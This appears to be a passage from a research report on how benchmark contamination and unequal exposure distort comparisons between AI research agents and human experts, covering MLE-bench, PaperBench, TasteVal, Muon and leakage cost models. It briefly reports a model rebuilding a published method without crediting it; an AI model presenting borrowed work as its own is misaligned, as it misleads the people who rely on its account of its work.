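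Other differences favour the humans. Contestants often had weeks or months, whereas an agent has 24 hours. They could often submit five entries a day and see a score for each, while an agent on MLE-bench can only check whether its file is valid. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, which implies that a gap in scores may come from how the test was given rather than from what each side can do. Nobody has measured how much the humans' extra time or the agent's newer tools affect scores, so the two can't be assumed to cancel out.

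In live competitions, agents and humans work on the task at the same time. Li and colleagues entered CoMind in eight Kaggle competitions that were still running, and it ranked above 92.6% of human competitors on average. It came 35th of 788 teams in one on detecting aneurysms in medical scans. By MLE-bench's thresholds, CoMind would have earned a medal in all eight, compared with 36% of the old competitions. The two sets differ in difficulty, and rivals in the live competitions still had time to improve their entries, so this doesn't show that CoMind does better on new tasks. But the winners' write-ups can't explain its live ranks, because nobody had written them yet.

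A programming contest gives an even closer match in conditions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that attempted the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems during the contest, with the same time, internet access and number of submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best student scored 498.27.

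The developers had trained their models on 22,000 selected problems, which would take a student 60 years to solve at one a day. But neither the system nor the students had seen the contest problems, so the result is good evidence that the system can beat the best students on new problems of this kind, though not that it learns as efficiently as they do.

### PaperBench's eight participants

Starace and colleagues ran a human comparison for PaperBench. They recruited eight people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning, and screened them with a technical test. Each participant attempted the papers they felt most confident about replicating, and the team collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked part-time over four weeks, though only the best attempt at each paper continued after the first week. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT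 and any website not on the paper's blacklist.

One of the four continued attempts stopped at 24 hours, so the main comparison covers the other three papers. On these, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% in a 36-hour run, while the humans scored 41.4% after 48 hours. o1 led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after an hour, and the humans were ahead after 24 hours.

These results are from 2025, and o1 is now several generations old. AiScientist's more recent score of 33.7% can't be compared directly with the human score, which covers only three papers and counts only the best attempt at each. The human score therefore shows what a well-matched expert can do on a good attempt, which is better than someone with a doctorate would typically do. The o1 score, by contrast, is an average over repeated runs.

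The humans and o1 had nearly equal access, except that the humans could ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT for help, while o1 worked alone.

PaperBench avoids much of the problem of unequal exposure by giving the paper to both models and human participants. The exception is the authors' code, which a model may have trained on and a participant may have seen. A participant might feel confident about a paper because they work in the same field, have read the paper closely, or have used its code. A human baseline needs expertise in the field, but familiarity with the code would defeat the purpose of the blacklist.

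### Experts who read up first

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a later benchmark by two of PaperBench's creators, comes much closer to equal exposure. It tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, using eight new, unreleased AI research tasks. No solutions exist online, and copying a solution to a similar problem shouldn't score well. The person or model being tested describes each experiment, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everyone, writes and runs the code.

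Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. While studying, the experts knew only roughly what problem they would face. The preparation gave them some of the benefit of a model's wide reading without revealing the answer. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure compares how much computing time a model and the best expert need to reach the same score on each task. If the expert reaches a score in 20 GPU-hours and the model reaches it in 10, the model gets a 2. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. This shows that a current model can outperform experts on research tasks that neither had seen, but the tasks are small and easy to score, so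 it doesn't show that the model is better at frontier research in general.

One of the team's further experiments shows how unequal access can affect such a comparison. On four tasks, they withheld the scoring method and the data for checking solutions from two models. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores available, so 0.54 probably understates the model's relative ability.

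TasteVal also gives some evidence that human experts draw on published work as models do. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and classify the solutions that people and models chose to submit. Of the humans' solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts in a new way, and 8% changed the structure of a published part. None of the humans' solutions or the 540 model solutions contained an invented component. An evaluator who disqualified agents for building on published ideas would therefore have to disqualify the experts too.

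Using a published idea is different from reproducing a finished answer. Few people could write out a winning Kaggle program from memory, but a model may be able to if it saw enough copies in training. Human researchers are also expected to credit what they borrow. In Epoch AI's test of invention, GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt a published method without mentioning it. The ML Marathon contest allows teams to borrow published methods, but a team that did so without credit would break its code of conduct.

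### A person who had read the answer

The argument from parity is weakest when the agent has read a solution to the target task itself. Suppose a research group recruits ten engineers as a human baseline for the wrist competition, then learns that one of them had studied the winning solution. The group would almost certainly exclude that person. To treat humans and models equally, it would also have to exclude a model that trained on the same solution.

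In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) tested whether people and an image classifier could learn to recognise a new kind of object from one example, and took care to limit the participants' prior knowledge. Real objects would have given people an advantage, so the team used computer-generated shapes that nobody could have seen before. They also accepted only participants who had never taken part in one of their laboratory's tasks.

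In 2022, Cowley and colleagues were mainly concerned that people would bring more experience to a test than an algorithm could. But a language model often brings more than a person does. Li and colleagues collected 12,951 Kaggle discussions. At five minutes each, a person would need about 27 weeks of full-time work to read them. A model can train on all of them, along with the notebooks and much of the research literature.

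Defenders of the agent can reply that this breadth of knowledge is a real capability that benefits anyone who uses the model. On this view, a test that limited the model to what one person could read would understate what it can do.

Wide reading is as fair for a model as for a human researcher, and it should also help the model on a new elbow competition. But knowing the solution to the target task would disqualify a person from the baseline, so the comparison with human researchers doesn't excuse it in a model.

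A hospital might answer that it would hire an engineer who had studied the winning solution, so the baseline shouldn't exclude that engineer. For that hospital, it would be better to give the write-up to all ten engineers and to the agent. This is also the most practical way to equalise exposure for an old competition, because unlearning is unreliable. But the test would then compare how well people and agents carry out a known method, as PaperBench does, and would no longer show whether either could have found the method.

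### What to record about participants

Researchers can make these comparisons only if they know what their participants had already seen. Cowley and colleagues recommend reporting how much experience participants have with the field and the task, and excluding members of the research team from the baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemistry and biology, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Evaluators should also report any differences between the human test and the AI one, and justify using a different summary measure for people. PaperBench, for example, compares the best of three human attempts with an average for the model.

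Asking about exposure can be simple. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), a study comparing people with simulated people, used four well-known puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants reported which ones they had seen before. After allowing for age, the researchers estimated that each familiar puzzle added 0.167 points to a person's score, and they subtracted that amount for each one. Someone who solved three puzzles but had seen all four would get an adjusted score of 2.33 (3 − 4 × 0.167).

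That correction wouldn't work for most ML research benchmarks. It needs many participants with different amounts of exposure, and PaperBench had only eight. Differences between people could also look like effects of exposure, since someone who has seen many puzzles may simply enjoy them and be good at them. The correction can't be applied to a single model, because all its attempts come from the same training and so have the same exposure.

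Researchers can still ask the same questions about both sides. For the wrist competition, a basic record might look like this.

| What to ask each person | What to find out about the agent |
|---|---|
| Have you entered this competition, or read its write-ups or code? | Did its training data include such material, or end after it appeared? |
| Which similar competitions or papers have you worked on? | Did its developer train it on similar tasks? |
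| What did you read to prepare for this test, and for how long? | What did it look up during the run? |
| Which AI assistants did you use, and for what? | Which other models, tools and human-written instructions did it use? |

Organisers already collect some of the information in the right-hand column. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, had an AI track in 2026 and released its tasks to AI developers when the students' round began (IOAI, 2026). The developers had to declare whether a run involved internet access, search tools, several agents or human-written prompts. These declarations cover the run but not the model's training, which is harder to document. This gap matters less with new tasks, because no model can have trained on their solutions.

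On old tasks, AI assistants can expose human participants to published solutions. An engineer who has never heard of the wrist competition could ask an assistant for advice, and the assistant could suggest cropping because it had trained on the winners' write-up. The engineer would then have the same exposure as the agent, despite having truthfully reported none. Researchers therefore need to record which assistant each participant used and when its training data ended, or ban assistants from the baseline.

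## When does a winning technique become ordinary practice?

An AI assistant might also suggest cropping without having seen the winners' write-up, because the idea could since have become standard advice for X-rays. Winning techniques often spread this way. The winners publish a write-up, entrants in other competitions copy the method, programmers add it to a software library, and tutorials and textbooks start to recommend it. Eventually engineers use it by default, and many don't know where it came from.

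A winning technique becomes ordinary practice when people unconnected with the original competition get good results from it on other tasks. An engineer who has never heard of the competition then has a reason to try it, and knowing it should help an agent with new work. Libraries and textbooks make the technique easier to find, but it is already ordinary practice by the time they include it. The winners' exact program and settings are still answers to the original task, even if the method becomes famous.

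### XGBoost

XGBoost is a free program that learns from tables of data, such as a shop's sales records. It uses decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a row of the table and ends in a number. The prediction for a row x is the sum of the numbers from K trees:

ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

XGBoost builds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining error. A penalty, λ, keeps the corrections small. Suppose four houses end up on the same branch of a new tree, and the current prediction for each is $10,000 too low. With λ set to 1, XGBoost divides the total error of $40,000 by 4 + 1 and raises each prediction by $8,000 instead of the full $10,000.

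Chen and Guestrin (2016) presented XGBoost as a faster form of gradient boosting, a method that entrants had already used in the Netflix Prize. On a single machine, XGBoost ran more than ten times faster than popular alternatives, and it could handle missing values by learning which branch to send them down.

In 2015, Kaggle's blog published 29 winning solutions, all from top-three teams. XGBoost appeared in 17, eight of which used no other kind of model. Deep neural networks, the next most popular method, appeared in 11. The Kaggle problems included predicting shop sales, sorting particle-physics events and classifying malware. All of the top ten teams in that year's KDD Cup, a separate contest, also used XGBoost. *XGBoost* (2018), a paper on a version for GPUs, called the program "a tool of choice" and listed interfaces for four programming languages.

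These figures show that XGBoost was common among winners, but not that it helped them win. If 59% of the losing teams had also used it, it would have given the winners no advantage. Chen and Guestrin say that analyzing the particular data and feature engineering (computing useful new columns from the raw ones) played an important role.

XGBoost was probably never specific to any one of the 17 competitions, since winners of so many others were using it at the time. An agent that chooses it for one of these competitions therefore reveals almost nothing about whether it has read the winning write-up. Using a particular set of engineered columns would be much stronger evidence that it had.

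### Muon

The optimizer Muon did start out as a way to win particular contests, and its spread is easier to date. An optimizer is the rule for changing the numbers inside a network after each batch of training data. For years, the usual choice for language models was AdamW.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The May 2024 baseline took 45 minutes. Better settings and a more modern design cut this to 31.4 minutes in June, and Muon cut it to 24.9 minutes on 4 October. These times appear in both BlinkDL's copy of the project's page, in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce such records.

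Muon changes the shape of each update. An ordinary update to a layer of the network is a matrix G, which mathematicians can write as USVᵀ. The numbers in S show how strongly the update pushes in each direction, and a few directions can dominate. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, so that it pushes about equally hard in every direction. Computing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and applies a formula five times that changes each strength s as follows:

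s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A weak direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. The inventors found that this rough result worked well enough.

Many of these design choices came from an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, so Muon was only partly a response to the NanoGPT task. Muon also cut the CIFAR-10 record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6, according to its PyPI page. But in October 2024 people had little reason to expect it to work for large language models. According to the speedrun's own page, some of its methods were unlikely to scale.

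Within about a year, companies had used Muon to train some of the largest open models. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Varun Srivastava, 2025) names Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-4.5, from Zhipu AI. Muon is now built into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and NVIDIA supports it in Megatron, its software for training very large models. PyTorch also lists Muon among the components of nanochat, a small project for learning how chatbots work.

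By 2026 Muon was close to a default for new large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it for most of the model and AdamW for a few parts, such as the layers that take in words and predict them. *Motif 3* (2026) names it as the primary optimizer throughout training. Three months after the DeepSeek-V4 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compared a refined version with a baseline it calls "vanilla Muon", the technique that had broken records in 2024.

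Muon had also returned to competitions. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a contest to train models for tabular data. The first improvement on the baseline was Muon, with code adapted from the NanoGPT speedrun.

If success elsewhere makes a technique ordinary practice, Muon stopped being an answer to the speedrun in 2025, when Moonshot and Zhipu trained large models with it. It still isn't the best choice everywhere. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, but AdamW worked better for one type of weight. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to a design and software that happened to suit Muon, and argues that Muon needs to take less compute and become more flexible before it can replace AdamW generally.

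### The method and the winning recipe

Muon's history also shows that general practice can differ from what works best on the original task. Moonshot's engineers found that plain Muon let some of the model's weights grow too large in long training runs. They fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and DeepSeek-V4 also uses it. But Srivastava reports that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the short NanoGPT speedrun. A more selective version, proposed in October 2025, later helped set a new record.

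An agent that had learned about Muon only from reports on large models would probably add ordinary weight decay and lose time in the speedrun. An agent that remembered the record-holders' script would leave weight decay out or use the selective version. Both agents would know Muon, but the second would also know the answer to this task from the script.

Other speedrun tricks had not spread. Larry Dial's *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes the record falling from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Many of the improvements behind that drop had not yet appeared in print outside the project's code repository. An agent that reproduced several of them at the time would very likely have learned them from the repository, whereas its use of Muon would have been unremarkable.

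Similarly, cropping to the joint could become standard for all X-rays while the winners' exact crop size remained useful only for the wrist competition. Even an old competition's write-up can therefore contain both ordinary practice and details that help only on that competition.

### Old tasks get easier

A winning technique that becomes a default can make an old medal easier to win, as better pretrained networks can, even for an agent that has never read about the competition. Sometimes the agent benefits without choosing the technique. On 18 October 2024 the NanoGPT record fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes because the team upgraded to a new version of PyTorch. Anyone who ran the earlier script with the new version would have cut the time by the same 8%.

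Suppose a medical-imaging library now crops X-rays to the joint automatically, and that this raises the standard approach's score in the wrist competition from 0.930 to 0.948, enough for bronze. An agent that calls the library would score the same whether or not it had trained on the winners' write-up, because the improvement comes from the library.

Yet the medal is not evidence that the agent could have found the winners' idea on its own. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even their difficulty ratings for MLE-bench's competitions may need updating as the field advances.

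It is better to run today's standard approach and score the agent on what it adds. If the library's defaults reach 0.948 and the agent reaches 0.951, it has added 0.003. Measured against the old standard of 0.930, it would appear to have added 0.021. But the new baseline already includes the winners' idea, cropping, so an agent that worked it out for itself would get no credit.

### Lessons from other competitions

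If a technique has become ordinary practice, an agent should be able to learn it from other tasks. In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Bihui Jin and colleagues tested how much such lessons help. To build their benchmark, MLE-InsightBench, they sorted 160 Kaggle competitions launched since 2020 into 12 groups, such as medical images and forecasting. They used one competition from each group as a target task and the other 148 as sources of advice.

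Its main rule excludes any source competition that the target could have influenced, either because the source is a later edition of the same series or because the source's entrants reused the target's solutions. Earlier editions are allowed, so an agent predicting the results of the 2025 college basketball tournament may learn from contests about previous tournaments, as a human entrant would.

Excluding the target by name would not be enough. If the target were the first of the two AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize contests, a filter that removed only that contest would leave in the second, which is described as building on the first. One of the second contest's gold-medal programs reuses code from the first contest's winning solution, so advice drawn from that program could reveal the answer to the first contest without mentioning it. If the second contest were the target, using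 the first would be fine.

Jin and colleagues considered choosing the newest competition in each group, but some of the newest were impractical to run, and the benchmark would have lost useful sources. Their rule can therefore admit a source that is newer than the target if the source doesn't depend on the target. Such dependence is hard to rule out completely, since an entrant may have read the target's write-ups and borrowed an idea without reusing any code.

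Most systems that collect advice from old competitions have weaker protection against contamination than this experiment did. Some search the web while solving the task and could find write-ups of the target competition. Such concerns contributed to a pause in new submissions to the MLE-bench leaderboard. In this experiment, the agent under test had no web search. A separate AI agent wrote the advice, and the team blocked that agent from web addresses matching 1,985 patterns linked to the target competitions.

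That agent read the winners' write-ups and code from the source competitions and produced three kinds of advice: 148 summaries of how teams won particular competitions, 12 guides to whole groups of competitions, and 16 notes on diagnosing common problems. Most of the advice pairs a condition with an action, so an agent can ignore items that don't fit its task. The group guides leave out recommendations that only one competition supports.

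The agent under test, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had 12 hours and one GPU for each attempt, and made six attempts at each target with the advice and six without. Because the competitions use different scoring formulas, the team converted the scores to a common scale:

normalized score = (x − L) / (U − L)

Here x is the score of one attempt, and L and U are the worst and best scores on that task among the attempts without advice and those with the full set. The average rose from 0.302 without advice to 0.676 with it, so a typical attempt moved from about a third of the way between the worst and best scores to about two-thirds. This doesn't mean the agent's models became more than twice as accurate. Scores improved on all 12 tasks, 11 of them by a statistically significant amount.

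Most of this gain seems to come from general advice. The agent always saw its group's guide in full, but saw only the titles and short descriptions of the other items unless it chose to open them. It opened at least one in 19 of 72 attempts. In a separate test, the group guides alone raised the average to 0.595, nearly four-fifths of the full gain.

The advice also helped a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on one of the two tasks the team tried. Its average score on matching photographs of the same scene rose from 42.8 to 52.0, against a gold-medal threshold of 43.3. On the other task, the improvement was too small to be significant.

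### The energy forecast

One target task is to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels produce and consume each hour. During the test, the program receives new data one day at a time, but the latest electricity and customer figures are always two days old. The four source competitions in this group involved COVID-19 cases, small businesses and shop sales, not energy.

In one attempt without advice, the agent used averages of electricity use up to two hours before the hour it was forecasting. These figures existed in the historical data, so its own check gave a promising average error of 29.24. In the real test they were not yet available, so the program filled the gaps with zeros, and its error rose to 234.15.

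An attempt with the advice differed in three ways.

| Advice from other competitions | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Use only past values that will be available when the forecast is made | It used electricity figures at least 48 hours old |
| Allow for changes in the total behind a rate, such as population | It predicted production per unit of solar capacity, then multiplied by each customer's capacity |
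| Match outside data to the date when it actually became available | It used customer data from two days earlier, in training as well as in the test |

Its own check now gave a slightly worse but more realistic error estimate of 31.91, and the error in the real test was 57.12. Over six attempts each, the average error fell from 228 without advice to 64.8 with it, and every attempt with advice beat the best one without.

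The advice about rates came partly from a competition on forecasting the number of small businesses per person in American counties. People would praise an engineer who had learned it there for having experience. The improvement is good evidence that lessons can transfer between quite different subjects, and that published solutions can produce a large gain even when the solution to the target task is not among them.

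The experiment doesn't control what DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned beforehand, and the language model may have trained on solutions to the targets. Jin and colleagues point out that this would also affect the attempts without advice, so it could inflate all the scores without explaining the difference between attempts with and without advice.

That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A piece of advice could prompt the model to use a winning solution from its training data that it would not otherwise have used. The training data of the model that wrote the advice may also have included the targets' solutions. That model had to cite a source passage for every item, but those solutions could still have influenced which passages it picked. In the energy example, the advice is enough to explain the changes. To settle the question for the other tasks, the team could repeat the experiment on competitions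 that closed after both models finished training.

### Four criteria for common knowledge

An evaluator who wants to treat some techniques as common knowledge needs a way to recognise them. Four possible criteria give different results for Muon and for the tip from the wrist competition's winners about the hospital that missed fractures.

| Criterion | Muon in October 2024 | Muon in late 2026 | The hospital tip after ten years |
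|---|---|---|---|
| Age | New | Two years | Ten years |
| Independent reuse | Hardly any | Several companies | None |
| Presence in standard libraries | No | Yes | No |
| Benefit on unrelated tasks | Early signs, on small pictures | Yes, in most tests | None |

A technique's age is the easiest criterion to check but the least informative. Muon became ordinary practice in about a year, while the hospital tip will never help with any other task, however old it gets. The relevant date can also be unclear, because a method such as gradient boosting is older than its XGBoost implementation.

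Independent reuse is better evidence, because a company that trains a large model with a poor optimizer wastes a lot of money. But an evaluator should ask why each team adopted the technique, because five companies that copied one another's settings provide less evidence than two that ran their own comparisons.

A technique's addition to a library has a clear date, and it matters directly to an agent, which can then call the technique by name. Muon's inventor published his own package on PyPI, where any programmer can upload code, so this showed only that the method was available. Muon's inclusion in PyTorch is a stronger sign of ordinary practice, because other people maintain that library. PyTorch also offers Moonshot's version of the learning-rate adjustment, which lets engineers reuse settings they had tuned for AdamW.

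Testing whether a technique helps on unrelated tasks comes closest to the definition of know-how, but it takes the most work, and the results depend on the details. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW for fine-tuning six existing language models, and Muon had the higher average on five. In another of its experiments, the better optimizer for fine-tuning was the one used in pretraining. On school maths problems, a model pretrained at length with Muon scored 33.8 when fine-tuned with Muon and 30.8 with AdamW, while one pretrained with AdamW scored 27.8 with AdamW and 26.4 with Muon.

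Published results can also overstate a technique's benefits. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the research team's summary of its 2025 optimizer comparison, concludes that newer optimizers save less time compared with AdamW than their inventors claimed, and that one badly chosen setting can shrink the advantage. In the full paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), changing one part of Muon's learning-rate schedule raised a small model's loss from 3.464 to 3.516. Someone who knows only that Muon works may therefore get little benefit from it.

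A technique can help on many tasks before many people know about it, as Muon did in October 2024. Test labels can be widely posted and still be useless on other tasks. To predict how an agent will do on new work, an evaluator should give most weight to how much a technique helps on unrelated tasks. For a comparison with human engineers, the technique's reuse and its inclusion in libraries matter more, because they show what a competent engineer would have tried anyway.

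None of the four criteria can establish that the agent invented something, since even one obscure write-up in its training data could have supplied the idea. The causal rule from MLE-InsightBench is better suited to testing for invention, but it would be very hard to apply to a language model's whole training data. If the target were the NanoGPT speedrun, the rule would exclude the reports on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, PyTorch's documentation for Muon, and every tutorial that recommends Muon. Testing a model trained without these sources could show whether an agent can rediscover Muon, but the results would be a poor measure of how well an agent with up-to-date knowledge trains language models.

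## Does it matter that the agent already knows the method works?

In the weakest form of leakage, the agent remembers only that an idea worked. It can know that Muon works, for example, without remembering any of its code or settings. In the wrist competition, it would remember that the winners cropped the X-rays to the joint, but not how they located the joint or how much they cut away. This knowledge can still save the agent most of the work, because much of research is trying ideas that fail.

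### The cost of searching

Suppose an agent has 20 candidate ideas, exactly one of which works, and each takes 8 GPU-hours to test. With no other information, the agent tests them in random order until it finds the one that works. That idea is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to 20, so the agent needs (1 + 20) / 2 = 10.5 tests on average, or 84 GPU-hours. An agent that remembers which idea works needs only one test, or 8 GPU-hours, which is about 90% less.

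Under a deadline, knowing that the method works can decide whether the agent succeeds. MLE-bench allows 24 hours on one GPU, which is enough for three of these tests, so an agent without that knowledge has a 15% chance of finding the right idea in time.

Real researchers favor ideas that look promising rather than choosing at random. The table shows how the results change when the agent starts with an opinion about the ideas.

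| What the agent believes beforehand | Average cost in GPU-hours | Chance of success within 24 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 ideas are equally likely | 84 | 15% |
| One idea is the favourite, and it is right half the time | 48 | 55% |
| The right idea is the least promising of the 20 | 160 | 0% |
| It knows which idea works | 8 | 100% |

In the second row, the agent needs only one test half the time. Otherwise it tests the favourite and then an average of ten others, so the overall average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 tests. Being told the answer would save this agent 40 GPU-hours and the agent in the third row 152. Leaked knowledge therefore saves the most compute when the successful method is surprising, and surprising methods are the ones a test of discovery needs most.

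The model also assumes that all ideas take the same amount of compute to test. If they don't, the agent should begin with those that offer the highest chance of success per GPU-hour. A bigger simplification is that the agent has already thought of the right idea. If cropping isn't on its list, testing the ideas on the list won't reveal it. Remembering that cropping won gives the agent both the idea and the knowledge that it works.

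Finally, one test in the model is enough to show whether an idea works, but good ideas often fail at first because of a bug. If the right idea fails half the time for this reason, and the uninformed agent repeats the whole list whenever nothing works, that agent needs on average 30.5 tests, or 244 GPU-hours. The informed agent needs on average two tests, or 16 GPU-hours, because it knows that a failure means it should look for the bug.

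### Hints in the NanoGPT speedrun

Replication tasks such as PaperBench give agents this knowledge openly. In a test of discovery, the same knowledge removes most of the difficulty.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* includes both kinds of task. Each of its 19 tasks starts from the program behind one NanoGPT record and asks the agent to match the next record. In some runs the agent gets no help. In others it gets hints about what the next record-holder changed, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in prose, or a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

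(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

The first improvement cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes. An agent that reached 38.2 minutes would score 6.8 / 13.6, or 50%.

The table gives average scores for two of the four models tested. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 20% | At most 20% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
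| Imitation paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

A prose description gives the agent more than the knowledge that an idea works, but it helped o3-mini little if at all. Pseudocode, which also shows how to implement the idea, at least doubled o3-mini's score. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. These models had more trouble implementing the improvement than choosing it.

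The results probably understate how much a leak helps current agents, since both models date from early 2025 or before. They may also understate how much it helped those two models, because many of the records may have been in their training data. If so, the models had leaked knowledge even in the runs without hints.

Reading a hint during a task may also be less useful than having learned the same thing in training. One record relied on FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that may have been too new for the models to know. When the researchers gave the models an explanation with examples, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 9% to 7%.

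### Predicting which idea will win

Researchers can also shorten a search legitimately by judging which ideas are likely to succeed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can learn this skill. The model reads descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicts which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The descriptions leave out the results.

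The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from earlier papers and gave it a tool for searching the literature. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with the search tool, and other leading models of the time scored about the same. On 45 pairs about language-model research, the system scored 64.4%, while majority votes of five experts scored 48.9%.

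A model that had seen the results in training could pass this test without any judgement. To guard against this, the team included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training cutoff of 1 June 2024 in every test pair, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. Scores before fine-tuning were also near chance, which suggests the model wasn't recalling the results, although fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally use.

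The most direct check used 33 pairs based on research projects that nobody had put online. The system got 21 right (63.6%). That is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 80%, so this check alone can't rule out guessing.

A model could also do well without knowing any particular result by always picking the newer idea, because researchers seldom publish a method that loses to older ones. Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the newer idea had won, and accuracy hardly differed between the two groups. Accuracy also did not drop noticeably when they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing ideas.

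Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, report a similar result with a much smaller model. After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, their main test does less to rule out recall. No idea appears in both the fine-tuning and test sets, but both sets cover the same years, so the original model could have read about the test ideas before fine-tuning.

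To address this, Mule and colleagues built another test set of 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later. But some models were trained on data from 2024. According to *FIRE-Bench*, GPT-5's training data runs to 30 September 2024, so it could include many of those papers.

Suppose an agent in the search model uses such judgement to rank its 20 ideas, and the right one has a 77% chance of ranking above any given wrong one. On average, 19 × 0.23 = 4.4 wrong ideas will come before it, so the agent needs 5.4 tests, or about 43 GPU-hours. Good judgement about halves the compute needed, from 84 GPU-hours, and it should do the same on a new problem. The further drop to 8 GPU-hours comes from knowing the outcome.

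A single run can't show which of these an agent relied on, since even an agent that chooses at random will start with the right idea one time in 20. It is better evidence of recall if an agent starts with the right idea on almost every published task but much less often on new ones.

### Clues in the task itself

An agent that has never read about a method can still learn something from the task's existence. Benchmark builders usually choose problems that somebody has solved. *FIRE-Bench*, for example, kept only papers with specific findings whose main experiments could run within 24 hours on modest hardware. An agent that recognises this kind of benchmark can infer that an experiment needing fairly little time and compute will produce a clear result.

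In ordinary research, nobody knows in advance that a method will work. Suppose a researcher begins with an even chance that one of her 20 ideas works. After ten failures, the chance has fallen to one in three, and she might reasonably give up. An agent that knows the answer is on its list has good reason to test the other ten. A leaderboard gives similar encouragement. In the wrist competition, the winning score of 0.960 shows that some method does much better than the standard approach, which scores 0.930.

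The wording of a question can reveal more. The question in one *FIRE-Bench* task is how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in a long prompt, which implies that the position matters. The published answer is that models do best when the information is at the beginning or end. Agents had some of their highest scores on this task, and *FIRE-Bench* attributes such successes to straightforward experiments. The paper behind this task was also very well known, so recall may have contributed.

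Citation counts can reveal which line of work succeeded. An evaluator might give an agent a search tool that returns only papers from before October 2024, to test whether it would have recognised Muon's promise. If the tool displays today's citation counts, the agent can pick the optimizer that other researchers went on to cite. The evaluator would need to hide the counts or restore them to their values at the cutoff date.

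### Rediscovering published findings

Discovery has a stricter meaning than success on a difficult task. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, define a discovery as a true statement that was absent from the model's training data. They are interested in a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling. If a statement on the frontier has a probability γ of being true, a model that asserts such statements will make, on average,

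γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for each false claim. With 20 equally likely ideas, γ is 1/20, which gives one discovery for every 19 false claims. A later paper reporting that one idea works takes that idea off the frontier. A model trained on the paper can still state the idea and test it, but by this definition it can't discover it.

Rediscovery tests are meant to recreate the original uncertainty by withholding the answer. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave agents the main research questions from three papers presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but not the findings, and switched off web access. The agents worked in Station, an environment where six of them choose their own research directions and read one another's reports. They recovered 62.7% of the papers' findings on average. Two other systems, Codex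 Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%.

An agent can know a paper from training even if the paper is withheld during the run. The agents used models from 2026, and their best result, 75.8%, came on the only paper from the 2025 conference, which the models were the most likely to have trained on. The paper's question is whether a program that plays a box-pushing game forms internal plans, and how those plans guide its behaviour, so the wording also hints at the answer.

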